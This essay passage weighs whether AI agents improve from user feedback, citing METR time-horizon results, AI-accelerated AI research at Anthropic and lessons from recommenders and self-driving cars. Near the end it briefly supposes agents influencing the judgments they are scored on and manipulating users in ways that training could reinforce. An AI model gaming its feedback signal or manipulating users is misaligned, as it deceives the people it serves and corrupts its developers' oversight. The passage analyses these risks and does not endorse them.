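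METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as self-contained and well specified, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours without knowing the project. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based horizons at 80% success with horizons based on OpenAI's and Google's data on their own staff's tasks. For the same models, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's numbers imply internal horizons of only about 12 and 9 minutes. But some of the internal tasks may have been impossible, which would lower those figures however good the models were.

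Models' judgment has also improved, though from a lower level. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but that the newest models' designs were "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Kapoor was not surprised that models still fell short on open-ended tasks.

None of this shows that deployment was responsible. Newsroom America attributes the gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning on problems that software can check, which needs no users. *METR Time Horizons* also linked the faster trend to reinforcement learning, and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once such training took up a sizable share of spending on computing. METR still found exponential growth in November, but that doesn't show whether the slowdown has begun, because growth can be exponential at a slower rate.

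A second source of progress is AI that does AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR estimated Anthropic's models had recently been improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks some of the speed-up came from progress becoming easier, for instance through reinforcement learning.

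An agent that writes code for its successor is in use, but the successor improves because of the agent's work, not because of data about how well the agent served people. This is closer to engineering by experiment, with AI doing some of the engineers' jobs. Recommenders and cars offer no precedent for it, because YouTube's ranking model could not have invented the top-K correction.

Outsiders can't break down the gains any further. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Cursor reports that live training adds modest gains to an agent built mostly in simulation, which suggests that deployment's share has been small. If so, METR's trend is not evidence for or against diminishing returns from learning from users. It does show that diminishing returns need not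 hold agents back, since agents can improve in other ways.

### Which lessons carry over

The lesson about proxies very probably applies to agents, because it has already held in live products and agents have more ways than recommenders to influence a judgment. Stale feedback is also as much a problem for Meta's chat characters as for news recommenders. Like carmakers, developers should expect to gain more from finding rare, informative failures than from storing every routine success.

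The size of the gains is less likely to carry over. Improvements of about 1% came from heavily tuned services competing for users' limited attention, while most agents are not heavily tuned and don't compete for attention. An explanation in words can convey as much as many clicks, so agents may not need millions of examples to learn something a person could tell them. The slow progress of self-driving cars should be a fair guide for agents whose mistakes are dangerous or hard to undo, but a poor one for work that people can easily check and reverse.

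Nobody knows yet how far lessons from one customer's tasks will help with another's, or whether users will notice manipulation before training reinforces it. Nobody has published a curve of how an agent's performance on long tasks grows with the amount of user feedback, either. Producing one would mean training copies of the same agent on, say, 1%, 10% and all of the available feedback, then testing them on new tasks from customers whose data was not used to train any of the copies.
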